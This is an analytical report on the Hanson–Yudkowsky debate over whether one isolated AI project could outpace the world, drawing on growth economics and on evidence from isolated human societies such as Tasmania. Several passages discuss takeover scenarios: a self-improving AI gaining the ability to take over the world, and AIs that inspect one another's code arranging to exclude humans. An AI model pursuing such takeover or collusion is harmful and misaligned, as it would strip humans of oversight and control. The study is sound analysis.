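# Can One Isolated AI Outpace the Rest of the World? Shared Knowledge and the Debate over Local and Distributed AI Progress

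## The dispute and the argument in five premises

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They debated it again in person in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 event. "Foom" is slang for an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities.

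Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson guessed from earlier economic transitions that the next one might bring a world economy that doubles every week to every month, two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. He described their largest disagreement at the outset as being about how likely a single hand-written AI was to go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

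### The two scenarios

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a small team, of the kind that already existed in 2008. The team adds a few deep insights of its own to published research and builds a program clever enough to rewrite its own code. Each rewrite makes the program better at finding the next one, and within weeks this self-improvement loop takes it from unnoticed to capable of taking over the world. The timescale of weeks comes from Hanson's summary. Yudkowsky considered it less important than his critics did, and wrote that his argument would still hold if the process took two years. This report calls the outcome local growth, because one project's gains stay with it and put it far ahead of all others.

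Hanson pictured a large community of AI developers with paying customers. Most of the developers follow common standards, and most of what one developer's system has learned is useful to the others. The systems improve mainly by accumulating this shared knowledge, and the more they have, the faster they add to it. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but Hanson wrote that it becomes hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. In distributed growth of this kind, many projects advance together because gains spread among them.

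### What a neural network learns, and where it keeps it

Both scenarios depend on what an AI's knowledge consists of and whether that knowledge can move from one system to another. In 2008 the debaters mostly had in mind hand-written programs and "emulations" (software copies of scanned human brains), which Hanson expected to arrive first. Yudkowsky recalled telling an acquaintance that he was emphatically not using neural networks. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks, so testing the argument against current AI requires a few terms that the 2008 debate didn't need.

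A neural network is a program built from many copies of one small calculation. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a separate multiplier, adds up the products, and passes the result, after a simple adjustment, to further units. The multipliers are called weights. A large network has billions of them, and training sets their values automatically. The network starts with random weights and makes a guess about an example, such as a sentence with the next word missing. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the guess less wrong, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file and has the program to run it gets a second system with the same abilities.

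A whole network is trivial to duplicate, but extracting and transferring a single thing it has learned may be awkward. When a trained network processes the word "harbour", it turns the word into a long list of numbers and uses that list in all its later processing of the word. The list for "harbour" will resemble the list for "port" and differ greatly from the list for "spoon". A representation is the internal form in which a system holds what it has learned, such as these lists and the weights that produce them. Ordinary training doesn't fix which number stands for what, so two networks that started from different random weights may both use the word well yet hold it in lists that don't line up. A slice of one network pasted into the other would therefore normally produce nonsense.

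### Speed, concentration and control

Later readers have often taken the debate to be about speed. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it this way, with Hanson expecting a gradual change over decades and Yudkowsky expecting the change to take between a few hours and a few years. According to the post, whoever has the first AI has complete control in a fast takeoff, while ordinary political and economic competition decides the outcome in a slow one.

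That conflates three questions: how fast AI improves, how concentrated the improvement is (how far the best project is ahead of the second best and of the average), and who controls the result.

In response to a member of the Jane Street audience, both debaters agreed that a local outcome would be more likely if machines went from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability in a shorter time and all other speeds stayed the same. But Hanson added that the other speeds matter just as much, since a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. He also gave an example of fast growth with no leader, in which improvements of one percent turn up every day and everybody shares them. Compounded over a year, that is nearly 38-fold growth. A group that doubles its ability by itself has grown far less but has a lead over everyone else.

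The motion for the 2011 debate compared the share of the world that the first movers in an AI transition would come to dominate with the share that went to the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions. Accepting the motion does not settle who is in charge afterwards. When Hanson accused Yudkowsky in 2008 of framing technology as total war, Yudkowsky replied that a technology can give one party the option of dominating everyone else without determining whether that party takes the option, or what it does if it takes it. An AI stronger than all its rivals might leave people alone, depending on its values.

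### Two meanings of "isolated"

The word "isolated" is also ambiguous. It can describe a sealed system, which neither takes in outside knowledge nor shares its own, or a one-way system, which takes in outside knowledge but doesn't share its own.

Hanson's posts contain both kinds of system. He opened the exchange by asking readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep its main advances to itself until it can burst out and undercut most industries at once. UberTool is a one-way system, because nothing in its business plan stops it from reading the journals or buying parts. Two weeks later he reprinted passages from *Dreams of Autarky*, his 1999 essay against the habit of imagining self-sufficient colonies, factories and software. There he described something much closer to a sealed system. He attributed to believers in a local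 takeoff the assumption that progress in some powerful field depends only on advances within that field, which a small group can go on producing at will.

Yudkowsky was defending the one-way kind. His AI learns from a small group of programmer-teachers and later from a huge supply of online data, and its builders use published research. He also listed the possibility that a participant withdraws from a sharing agreement and builds private advantages while watching everyone else's open progress.

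This difference matters to the argument because a sealed system has only its own discoveries to build on, so a larger and more active world outside puts it in a worse position. A one-way system can also use everything the world publishes, so a more active world helps it. It can fall behind only if the others share discoveries with one another that they do not publish, or if it cannot use what they do publish. Yudkowsky pressed this point in 2011, when he asked whether there was any industry whose members shared innovations and could punish a firm that used them without publishing its own. Hanson did not name one. He answered that firms everywhere try to keep secrets and fail, so teams do not get very far ahead. This may well be true, but it depends on secrets leaking, not on the size of the world outside.

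### The argument

The closest Hanson came to setting out his case as a numbered proof was a list he posted in November 2008 of factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaks narrow the gap, and so do shared standards, which make leaks easier to use. The gap widens when earlier wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. So they largely agreed about which factors matter but disagreed about how large they are.

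With a knowledge pool defined as the people and systems that can use one another's additions to knowledge, the case against the isolated AI comes to this:

1. A larger knowledge pool adds knowledge faster.
2. AI systems can pool what they learn.
3. A leader cannot keep its additions private for long.
4. No self-improvement loop is strong enough to offset a smaller pool.
5. The largest pool spans many organisations.

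If all five hold, growth is distributed and no lone project pulls far ahead.

The argument against an isolated system depends on the first two premises, and each needs the other. If AI systems cannot use what other AI systems have learned, then each of a thousand projects can draw only on what its own systems have learned, and an isolated project loses little by being isolated.

The third premise covers the one-way system. Leaks limit a lead to the diffusion lag, the time between a leader's reaching a capability and others' matching it. How large a lead a given lag allows depends on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every *T* months and the others are *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. With a lag of six months, that factor is about 1.4 when ability doubles yearly and 64 when it doubles monthly. In a more extreme case from Yudkowsky, software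 minds run ten thousand times as fast as human ones, so a head start of fifty minutes is equivalent to nearly a year of research. "For long", in the third premise, therefore has to mean long relative to the leader's own rate of progress.

The fourth premise is needed because a small pool might use its knowledge so much better than a large one that size wouldn't matter. Whether this is possible depends partly on how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture (in Hanson's usage, a system's most important and least modular features) and how much from its content, the many small modular things it includes and has learned. The fifth premise is easy to overlook because Hanson's picture includes many developers from the start. Without it, a single company could still win even if the other four premises were true, because the largest pool might be that company's own systems, all built alike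 and sharing everything.

Yudkowsky denied the fourth premise most firmly. He thought AI projects might faithfully trade their progress up to some date and the next discovery might still give one of them the option of taking over. He also denied the second premise for AIs of different designs, arguing that each holds what it has learned in a form the others cannot read. He allowed exceptions for AIs built to the same design and, in the long run, for superintelligences. Hanson replied that competing products converge on shared standards. Against the third premise, Yudkowsky cited the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, as an organization that devotes resources to keeping secrets and succeeds. He said two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

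He objected less to the first premise, but he disputed measuring ability by the number of minds. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and that four chimpanzees do not equal one human. He did not attack the fifth premise directly, though his exception for AIs built to the same design shows where it is weak.

If only the second premise is false, the lone project loses its handicap but doesn't gain a lead. For one system to get far ahead of the rest, Yudkowsky also needs the fourth premise to be false. Incompatible minds would keep a project's gains from spreading to others, but the self-improvement loop would still have to make those gains large.

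Even if Hanson were right about all five premises, humans would still be at risk, because the premises concern the distance between one AI project and the others. Yudkowsky said several times that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not leave each other behind than to argue that AIs as a group will not leave humans behind. An improvement that one AI can sell to another is of almost no use to a biological brain, which was not designed to be upgraded. In an economy of such trades, humans would be like a country that cannot adopt any of the new technologies, and the AIs would gain by excluding them from the system. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not put those at risk by turning on one class of owners. Yudkowsky thought that minds able to inspect one another's code would have no trouble arranging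 to exclude humans.

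## Why a larger pool of knowledge should grow faster

The first of the five premises, that a larger knowledge pool adds knowledge faster, depends on a difference between ideas and most other useful things. Only one workshop can use a particular lathe at a time, but every workshop in the world can work from the same lathe design at once. Economists call the lathe a rival good and the design a nonrival one.

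Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on this property and later won a Nobel Prize for it. He contrasted a design with the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first and is lost when its owner dies. A design costs very little to copy compared with creating it, and people can still use it after its creator dies. In one example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive and makes 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year in one factory. With a second factory, it makes 4 trillion using the same design. If it had also doubled the engineering hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 trillion, so doubling all the inputs, including design work, would triple the output.

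A nonrival idea can still be private, because its owner can patent it or keep it secret. Romer assumed that a patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets but doesn't stop an inventor from learning from the patent while designing a "wodget". Every researcher in his model therefore has free access to everything anyone has discovered. He pointed out that one could assume otherwise, and in his equations a researcher with access to only part of the world's knowledge produces new designs in proportion to that part. An AI project that has cut itself off would also have access to only part of the world's knowledge.

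### The growth equation

Romer's model is one case of an equation that growth economists now use widely:

dK/dt = c · E^λ · K^φ

Here *K* is the stock of knowledge, dK/dt is the new knowledge added per year, *E* is research effort, which can be measured in researchers or money, and *c* is a constant. People who model AI progress also use this equation. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, applies the same form to improvements in AI software and computer chips, with research spending as the effort.

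The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort yields only about 41% more ideas, because teams race to make the same discoveries.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past knowledge affects new research. Old discoveries help people make new ones, as the microscope helped biologists, but the easy discoveries also come first and leave harder ones behind. φ measures the net effect, so it is positive when the help outweighs the added difficulty and negative when it doesn't.

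Dividing both sides by *K* gives percentage growth of c · E^λ · K^(φ−1). If φ is exactly 1, *K* drops out, and a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year forever. Romer assumed this. He conceded that it made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", but defended it by saying that there was no sign in recent history of research opportunities running out.

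If φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as knowledge accumulates, unless effort rises enough to compensate. With constant effort, the stock of knowledge eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(1−φ). *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives this result for values of φ from 0 up to 1. If φ is 0.5, for example, knowledge grows with the square of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage rate.

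If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises even when effort stays the same, and the stock in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date. A stock that starts out growing at 5% a year with φ at 1.5 becomes infinite in 40 years. No real quantity can do this, so φ can stay above 1 only for a limited period.

Romer used his model to compare two identical economies when isolated and when fully integrated. Integration doubles the number of skilled people whose discoveries each economy can build on, which raises both the growth rate and the fraction of skilled people who go into research. He thought this explained why even a country as populous as China or India gains from opening up, since a large population at home is no substitute for connecting with more research talent. As evidence he cited the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that patenting in early nineteenth-century American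 counties rose sharply after a canal or a dredged river connected them to water transport. But these connections brought customers as well as ideas, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of a larger pool of knowledge from that of a larger market.

Romer's version, in which φ is 1, predicts that a larger research force permanently raises the growth rate. Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, showed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that this prediction fails in industrialized economies, where the number of researchers rose greatly but growth did not speed up. He kept the rest of Romer's model and made φ smaller than 1. In his version, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research force is growing, and its size affects only how much knowledge there is. A larger pool still adds knowledge faster at first. Later its percentage growth falls to the rate of a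 smaller pool whose effort is growing equally fast, but it keeps a larger stock. The first premise holds in this weaker form, which is enough to put an isolated project behind, by an amount that depends on φ.

### How large is φ?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known estimates. It compares research effort with the progress it produced, in the American economy as a whole and in particular industries, products and firms. In nearly every case, effort had risen a great deal while progress had stayed level or slowed. The clearest case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

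Such figures give an estimate of φ. An eighteenfold rise over about half a century is roughly 6% a year, while the number of transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year. If λ is 1 and progress is steady, 1−φ equals the first rate divided by the second, which is a little under 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. Jones (2022) reports this value for chips in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, and a value of about −2 for the American economy as a whole. For corn and soybeans, φ is around −5 or −6.

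Doubling knowledge cuts the percentage growth that a given research force can produce by about 13% if the value is 0.8, and by 87.5% if it is −2.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this method infers the supply of ideas from economic growth, when regulation, market structure or something else may be holding growth back. They matched patents to Census Bureau records of every American firm with employees, and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.26% increase in its patents at the start of the period and a 0.48% increase at the end. They caution that patents cover only some of firms' ideas, and that these estimates are not causal.

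If patents are a fair count of new knowledge, a rising yield per dollar means that past knowledge helps on balance, so φ is above zero and not close to −2, though not necessarily as high as 1. Older estimates don't settle whether φ reaches 1 either. Those collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on past knowledge, and from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort.

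Other theorists kept φ at 1 but applied it to each product line separately. In their models, extra researchers spread across a growing number of product lines, so the number working on any one line stays about the same. A larger pool would then cover more subjects without advancing any of them faster, which would undercut the first premise for a race in a single technology. Jones answers that research has also become less productive within single lines, such as chips and crops.

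### A sealed project

Suppose an AI project has a share *x* of the world's research effort. It then cuts itself off, keeping a copy of everything known so far. From then on it learns only from its own work, while everyone else goes on sharing. Suppose the project is also better at research, so that with the same effort and the same stock of knowledge it produces *m* times as much new knowledge as the others would. How large must *m* be for the project to keep up?

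The two sides start with the same *K*, so that term cancels. The project adds knowledge in proportion to m · x^λ and the others in proportion to (1−x)^λ. The two are equal when

m = ((1−x)/x)^λ

A project with 1% of world effort needs to be 99 times as productive if λ is 1, and about 10 times if λ is 0.5. With 10% of world effort, it needs to be 9 times as productive if λ is 1, and 3 times if λ is 0.5. At exactly this level, it stays even with the rest of the world indefinitely, because both sides then follow the same equation from the same starting point.

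Duplication greatly reduces the handicap of isolation, because the rest of the world wastes a larger share of its effort on repeated work than a small project does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the same equation to study how AI researchers might speed up technology, takes λ to be three-quarters, following Bloom and colleagues. At that value, the 1% project would need to be 31 times as productive, and the 10% project about 5 times. Across older estimates of λ, from 0.10 to 0.85, the 1% project is always at a disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage is much less certain, since the project would need to be anywhere from 1.6 to 50 times as productive.

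The larger pool's advantage also depends on the form of the equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers an alternative in which ideas don't get harder to find and growth rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under that equation, if the world had ten million researchers and the sealed project had 100,000 of them, the rest of the world would grow only about 1.4 times as fast as the project.

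The size of the advantage the project needs also depends on where that advantage comes from. The calculation treats *m* as a multiplier on results, which is reasonable if the project has better methods or better judgement about what to try. If instead each of its researchers does the work of many, the advantage is extra effort and is subject to the same duplication. A 1% project would then need a factor of 99 whatever the value of λ.

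Most sealed projects would fall short of the required *m*, and φ determines what happens to them next. When φ is below 1, the gap eventually settles at a fixed ratio, because progress gets harder as knowledge grows and the side with more knowledge is slowed more. If the project is as productive as the rest of the world, the rest of the world ends up ahead by a factor of ((1−x)/x)^(λ/(1−φ)). With 1% of world effort and λ at 1, that factor is about 4.6 if φ is −2. If φ is 0.8, the gap still settles mathematically, but at a factor of more than nine billion.

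It would also take a very long time to open fully. Jones calculated that an economy growing at 2% a year would take 14 years to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% if φ is −2, and 203 years if φ is 0.8. Both times would be shorter if knowledge grew faster.

At φ equal to 1 the gap compounds without limit, and above 1 the larger pool reaches its explosion first. But a higher φ magnifies any lead, whoever holds it, so this argument doesn't only support Hanson's side. A sealed project with twice the *m* it needs would end up only 26% ahead of the world if φ is −2, but 32 times ahead if φ is 0.8. At φ of 1 or more, it would pull away permanently.

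### A one-way project

If the project can keep reading outside research, it no longer depends only on its own discoveries. Jones warns against applying the growth equation to single countries for a similar reason. Almost every country eventually benefits from ideas produced elsewhere, so growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not depend only on their own researchers' ideas. A country or firm with very few researchers can stay near the frontier this way.

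A one-way project with full access to published knowledge therefore can't be behind the pool, and its lead is the progress it makes during the diffusion lag:

lead ≈ pace of progress × diffusion lag

Suppose ability is measured on an index where equal steps represent equal proportional gains, and the leader gains 15 points a year. If the others are four months behind (an illustrative figure), the lead is 5 points. If progress becomes four times as fast and the lag stays at four months, the lead grows to 20 points. Leaks would have to speed up along with research to keep the lead at 5 points.

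The diffusion lag may be much shorter than the time a particular secret lasts. Suppose that a 1% project is no more productive than anyone else, that λ is 1, and that each of its discoveries stays secret for four months. If the rest of the world gains 5 points in those four months, the project adds about 0.05 points of its own, which the world matches in little more than a day. To stay four months ahead, a project must produce a large share of all frontier progress, either because it is big or because *m* is high.

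What if nothing ever leaked? The growth equation can answer this as well. Let *r* be the project's stock of knowledge divided by the rest of the world's, and let *s* be the amount the project adds, divided by the amount the rest of the world adds, when both have the same stock. If the project's secret discoveries don't overlap with what others publish, *r* settles where

r = 1 + s · r^φ

The table compares outcomes for a project with 10% of world effort when λ = 1. Each entry is the project's eventual stock of knowledge divided by the rest of the world's.

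| φ | Sealed, equally productive | One-way, equally productive | One-way, 9 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.00002 | 1.12 | 4.1 |
| 1 | shrinks towards 0 | 1.13 | grows without limit |

With ordinary productivity, perfect secrecy gives the one-way project a lead of about 10% for almost any value of φ. A sealed project of the same size loses half its standing in the mildest case and almost all of it in the others. At 9 times the ordinary productivity, a sealed project would only break even, while the one-way project would be well ahead, with a lead that would grow indefinitely if φ equals 1.

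So the growth equation is a much stronger argument against sealed systems than against one-way systems. A one-way project's lead stays small only if its discoveries leak or its productivity is not exceptional. In Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop, an AI's discoveries would also raise its own productivity, *m*. But if the others kept half of their discoveries among themselves, a small one-way project would settle at about half of their knowledge.

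### Better minds, and the cost of learning from others

The equation adds up research effort as a single quantity, so a hundred mediocre researchers count the same as one who gets a hundred times as much done. Yudkowsky's objection to counting minds applies here. If a discovery is beyond a certain kind of mind, more minds of that kind will not reach it, and *m* is effectively infinite for that discovery. The equation does not show how common such discoveries are.

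Jones thinks better researchers are unlikely to replace more researchers as a source of growth. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, researchers are better by a fixed amount but don't keep improving. For quality to grow steadily, people with twice as much education would have to learn twice as much per hour, and he sees essentially no evidence of that. His argument depends on human lives being short and on each person starting from nothing. A copied program doesn't start from nothing, so the conclusion may not carry over to AI. Jones also lists AI that augments or replaces human researchers among the things that could speed up growth.

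The equation also assumes that learning from others takes no time or effort. In Romer's model, researchers can use all of the world's knowledge as soon as it exists, but real researchers have to find it, understand it and adapt it to their work. This seems to get harder as knowledge accumulates. Fort and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, as knowledge in their field grows, inventors are older when they produce their first invention and work in larger teams.

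The pool's advantage depends heavily on how much of each other's work its members can use. Suppose 99 equal projects share a pool, one project of the same size is sealed, and λ is 1. If members can use everything the other members discover, each gains knowledge 99 times as fast as the sealed project. If they can use a tenth of it, the factor is about 11. If they can use a hundredth, it is about 2, and isolation is only a small disadvantage. Difficulty absorbing knowledge can also hold back a one-way project, especially one with an unusual design. If it can use less of the published knowledge than other projects can, it is partly sealed, even if unintentionally.

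## What isolated peoples and national economies show

When the last ice age ended, around 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the oceans and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited parts of the world. This left isolated populations of very different sizes. They had started with similar tools, and almost nothing passed between them for the next ten thousand years or so. According to the growth equation, the smaller populations should have fallen behind the larger ones.

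### Five regions separated by the sea

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compared five of these regions in about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage. In his model everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that before modern times better technology increased the number of people rather than making them richer. Populations grew until the land could only just support them. More people make more inventions, which feed still more people. If all five regions started with equally dense populations, the largest should have ended up with the best technology and the most people per square kilometre.

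| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and the Maya had farming, cities and calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who lacked the boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools used on the mainland. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to population, the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. With Flinders Island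 included, the chance is one in 120.

Those odds hold only if nothing else about the regions varies with their size. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could have produced the same ranking. An island as small as Flinders could lose its people to drought or disease, whatever tools they had. Tasmania was also roughly as densely populated as mainland Australia, or more so, which Kremer attributed to the desert covering over half of the mainland.

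The ranking is better evidence than the numbers in the last column. The model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population, and that estimate is at the low end of the published range. Kremer could raise the prediction to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger world population at the start and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The model is also extremely sensitive, and with the values he chose, the population of the Old World would become infinite in the 1570s. He relied on falling birth rates, which he modelled separately, to prevent this, and he called his assumptions "heroic".

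Even so, the gaps in population density are much larger than the differences in land area. The Old World had about twice as much land as the Americas and 13 times the population density. It had 11 times as much land as Australia and nearly 190 times the density. Part of this widening comes from a feedback in Kremer's model, in which more knowledge leads to more researchers, who produce more knowledge. The simple comparison of a sealed project with the rest of the world left this out because it held each side's research effort fixed. An AI project would have a similar feedback if its discoveries earned money that it could spend on more staff and computers.

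Kremer also tested his model on the world as a whole, treating it as one knowledge pool. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from then until 1600. Over most of history, the growth rate was roughly proportional to population, as expected if a larger pool adds knowledge faster. However, the early figures are very rough, and with only one world history, we cannot rule out another cause of the acceleration. The pattern also doesn't determine φ, the exponent on past knowledge, because Kremer showed that population growth would still speed up as population rose, though less sharply, if φ were zero and every invention added a fixed amount.

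### Tasmania's lost tools

Tasmania has attracted the most attention of the five regions because its people seem to have both fallen behind and lost technology. Jared Diamond's Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, which Kremer drew on, calls Tasmania's isolation the longest known in human history.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, set out the evidence and proposed a mechanism. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds of more specialized tools, including several kinds of net, multipronged fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon after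 that. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer.

Henrich explained this with a model of learning by imitation. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and most copies are worse than the original. A few learners do better than their teacher, through luck or experiment, and everyone then copies the best of them. Let *N* be the number of learners, *a* the amount by which a typical copy falls short, and *b* the spread of results among learners. The average skill then changes in each round by

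−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if the number of learners, *N*, is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577) and decays if it is smaller. The ratio *a*/*b* measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620 learners, and one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich took an earlier estimate that Tasmania had around 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, and reckoned that perhaps 800 of them would have been learning any given craft. If the number of learners had fallen to 800 from several thousand, the easier skill would have survived and the harder one would have slowly disappeared. This fits the archaeological record, in which stone tools improved while bone tools vanished.

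The formula uses the logarithm of *N*, so even a very large increase in the pool has a modest effect. Ten times as many learners can sustain a skill whose ratio is higher by 2.3. So even if Henrich was right, his model doesn't imply that knowledge grows in proportion to the number of people.

Another possible explanation is that Tasmanians stopped using equipment they didn't need in their climate, but Henrich's comparison with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego makes this less convincing. The Fuegians lived in similar or colder conditions and also ate seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with peoples to the north. The comparison can't separate the effect of the larger population from that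 of the contact.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the facts and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder. If a shrinking population loses its most difficult skills first, the baskets, canoes and shelters should have disappeared before the bone points. Henrich's longer list of losses includes things Tasmanians may never have had. Even the loss of fishing, the best-known item, is uncertain, since the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals.

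Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the most common practice, a larger population doesn't make anyone more skilled. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection, showing that if people copy the best performer some of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change more slowly but the critical population size stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether people in such societies seek out the best performer at all. Vaesen and colleagues accept that people in some societies do, citing a study of fishing, yam-growing and medicine in Fiji, but they reject assuming it everywhere.

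In Henrich's model, skills decay because people copy them badly. A computer copies a file of weights exactly, so a sealed AI project would have no comparable reason to lose knowledge it already had. The Tasmanian record is relevant to such a project because it shows how little people added in ten thousand years, a finding that depends much less on the disputed losses.

### Do larger groups have better tools?

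Tasmania is a single case, so researchers have looked for the same relationship across many societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of tools that people in ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early European contact. The number ranged from 13 on Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, to 71 in Hawaii. Islands with small populations had fewer and simpler types of tools.

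Two earlier studies of groups living on continents had found no such relationship. Kline and Boyd replied that those studies had no information about contact between groups and so didn't test the theory. A band of 200 people who regularly meet their neighbours may be learning from thousands, so counting only its members could greatly understate its knowledge pool. Islands make the size of the pool easier to measure.

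Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relationship in 40 groups of farmers and herders. Larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones. Mark Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique. By then he and his co-authors had counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible influence. Only two, the Pacific study and Collard's own, supported an effect of population size. Four of the other six found that toolkits varied only with the riskiness of the environment, presumably because people need more specialized equipment where a failed hunt is more dangerous.

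The two positive results also have weaknesses. Neither study controlled for specialization. Larger societies usually have more specialists, such as full-time smiths and carpenters, who can master more difficult crafts simply by practising more. Specialization is still an advantage of having more people, but it isn't the one in Henrich's model, and it doesn't require more people to learn the same thing.

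The answer also depends on how complexity is measured. Some researchers count the parts of a tool, while Henrich defined a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) uses an older definition from the economist Herbert Simon, in which complexity depends on how strongly the parts of a thing affect one another. With that definition, population played a much smaller role in the paper's models.

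The case for a simple rule that larger populations have better tools is therefore weak. Some of the negative results may come from counting the wrong population, as Kline and Boyd argued, but this may not explain all of them. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions a suggestion that the rule works better for farmers and herders than for hunter-gatherers. It also observes that size could matter in two ways, because a larger group has more inventors and is less likely to forget a tool that only a few people know how to make. An AI project is at little risk of forgetting what it has learned, so only the number of inventors is relevant to it.

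### Why some separation can help

Even if a larger knowledge pool adds knowledge faster, it may not be best for everyone to see everyone else's work. Boyd, who had earlier found that larger island populations have more tools, reached this result in an experiment with Maxime Derex.

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes an experiment in which 144 students in France tried to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients on a computer. The best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries, as Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains. The students worked in groups of six. In some groups, everyone could see all the other members' solutions, and in others, they could see only some of the members' solutions. According to Arizona State University's *The pitfalls of knowing more*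 (2016), nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex remedies, compared with 58% in the partially connected groups.

Copying a successful neighbour is usually sensible, but Derex told Arizona State University that it quickly reduced the variety of solutions in the fully connected groups. Once somebody found a fairly good remedy, the others adopted it and stopped exploring the alternative they would later have needed. Partially connected groups kept several approaches going long enough to combine them.

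The experimenters designed a problem whose best answer required combining two lines of work, so the result doesn't show how often real problems are like this. But the same effect appears in simulations. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* measured how long simulated populations of 64, 144 and 324 took to combine separate discoveries. Fully connected populations took about 65% longer than partially connected ones. Larger populations took about 40% less time than smaller ones with the same pattern of connections. The two effects are about the same size, so a large, fully connected population would take roughly as long as a smaller, partially connected one.

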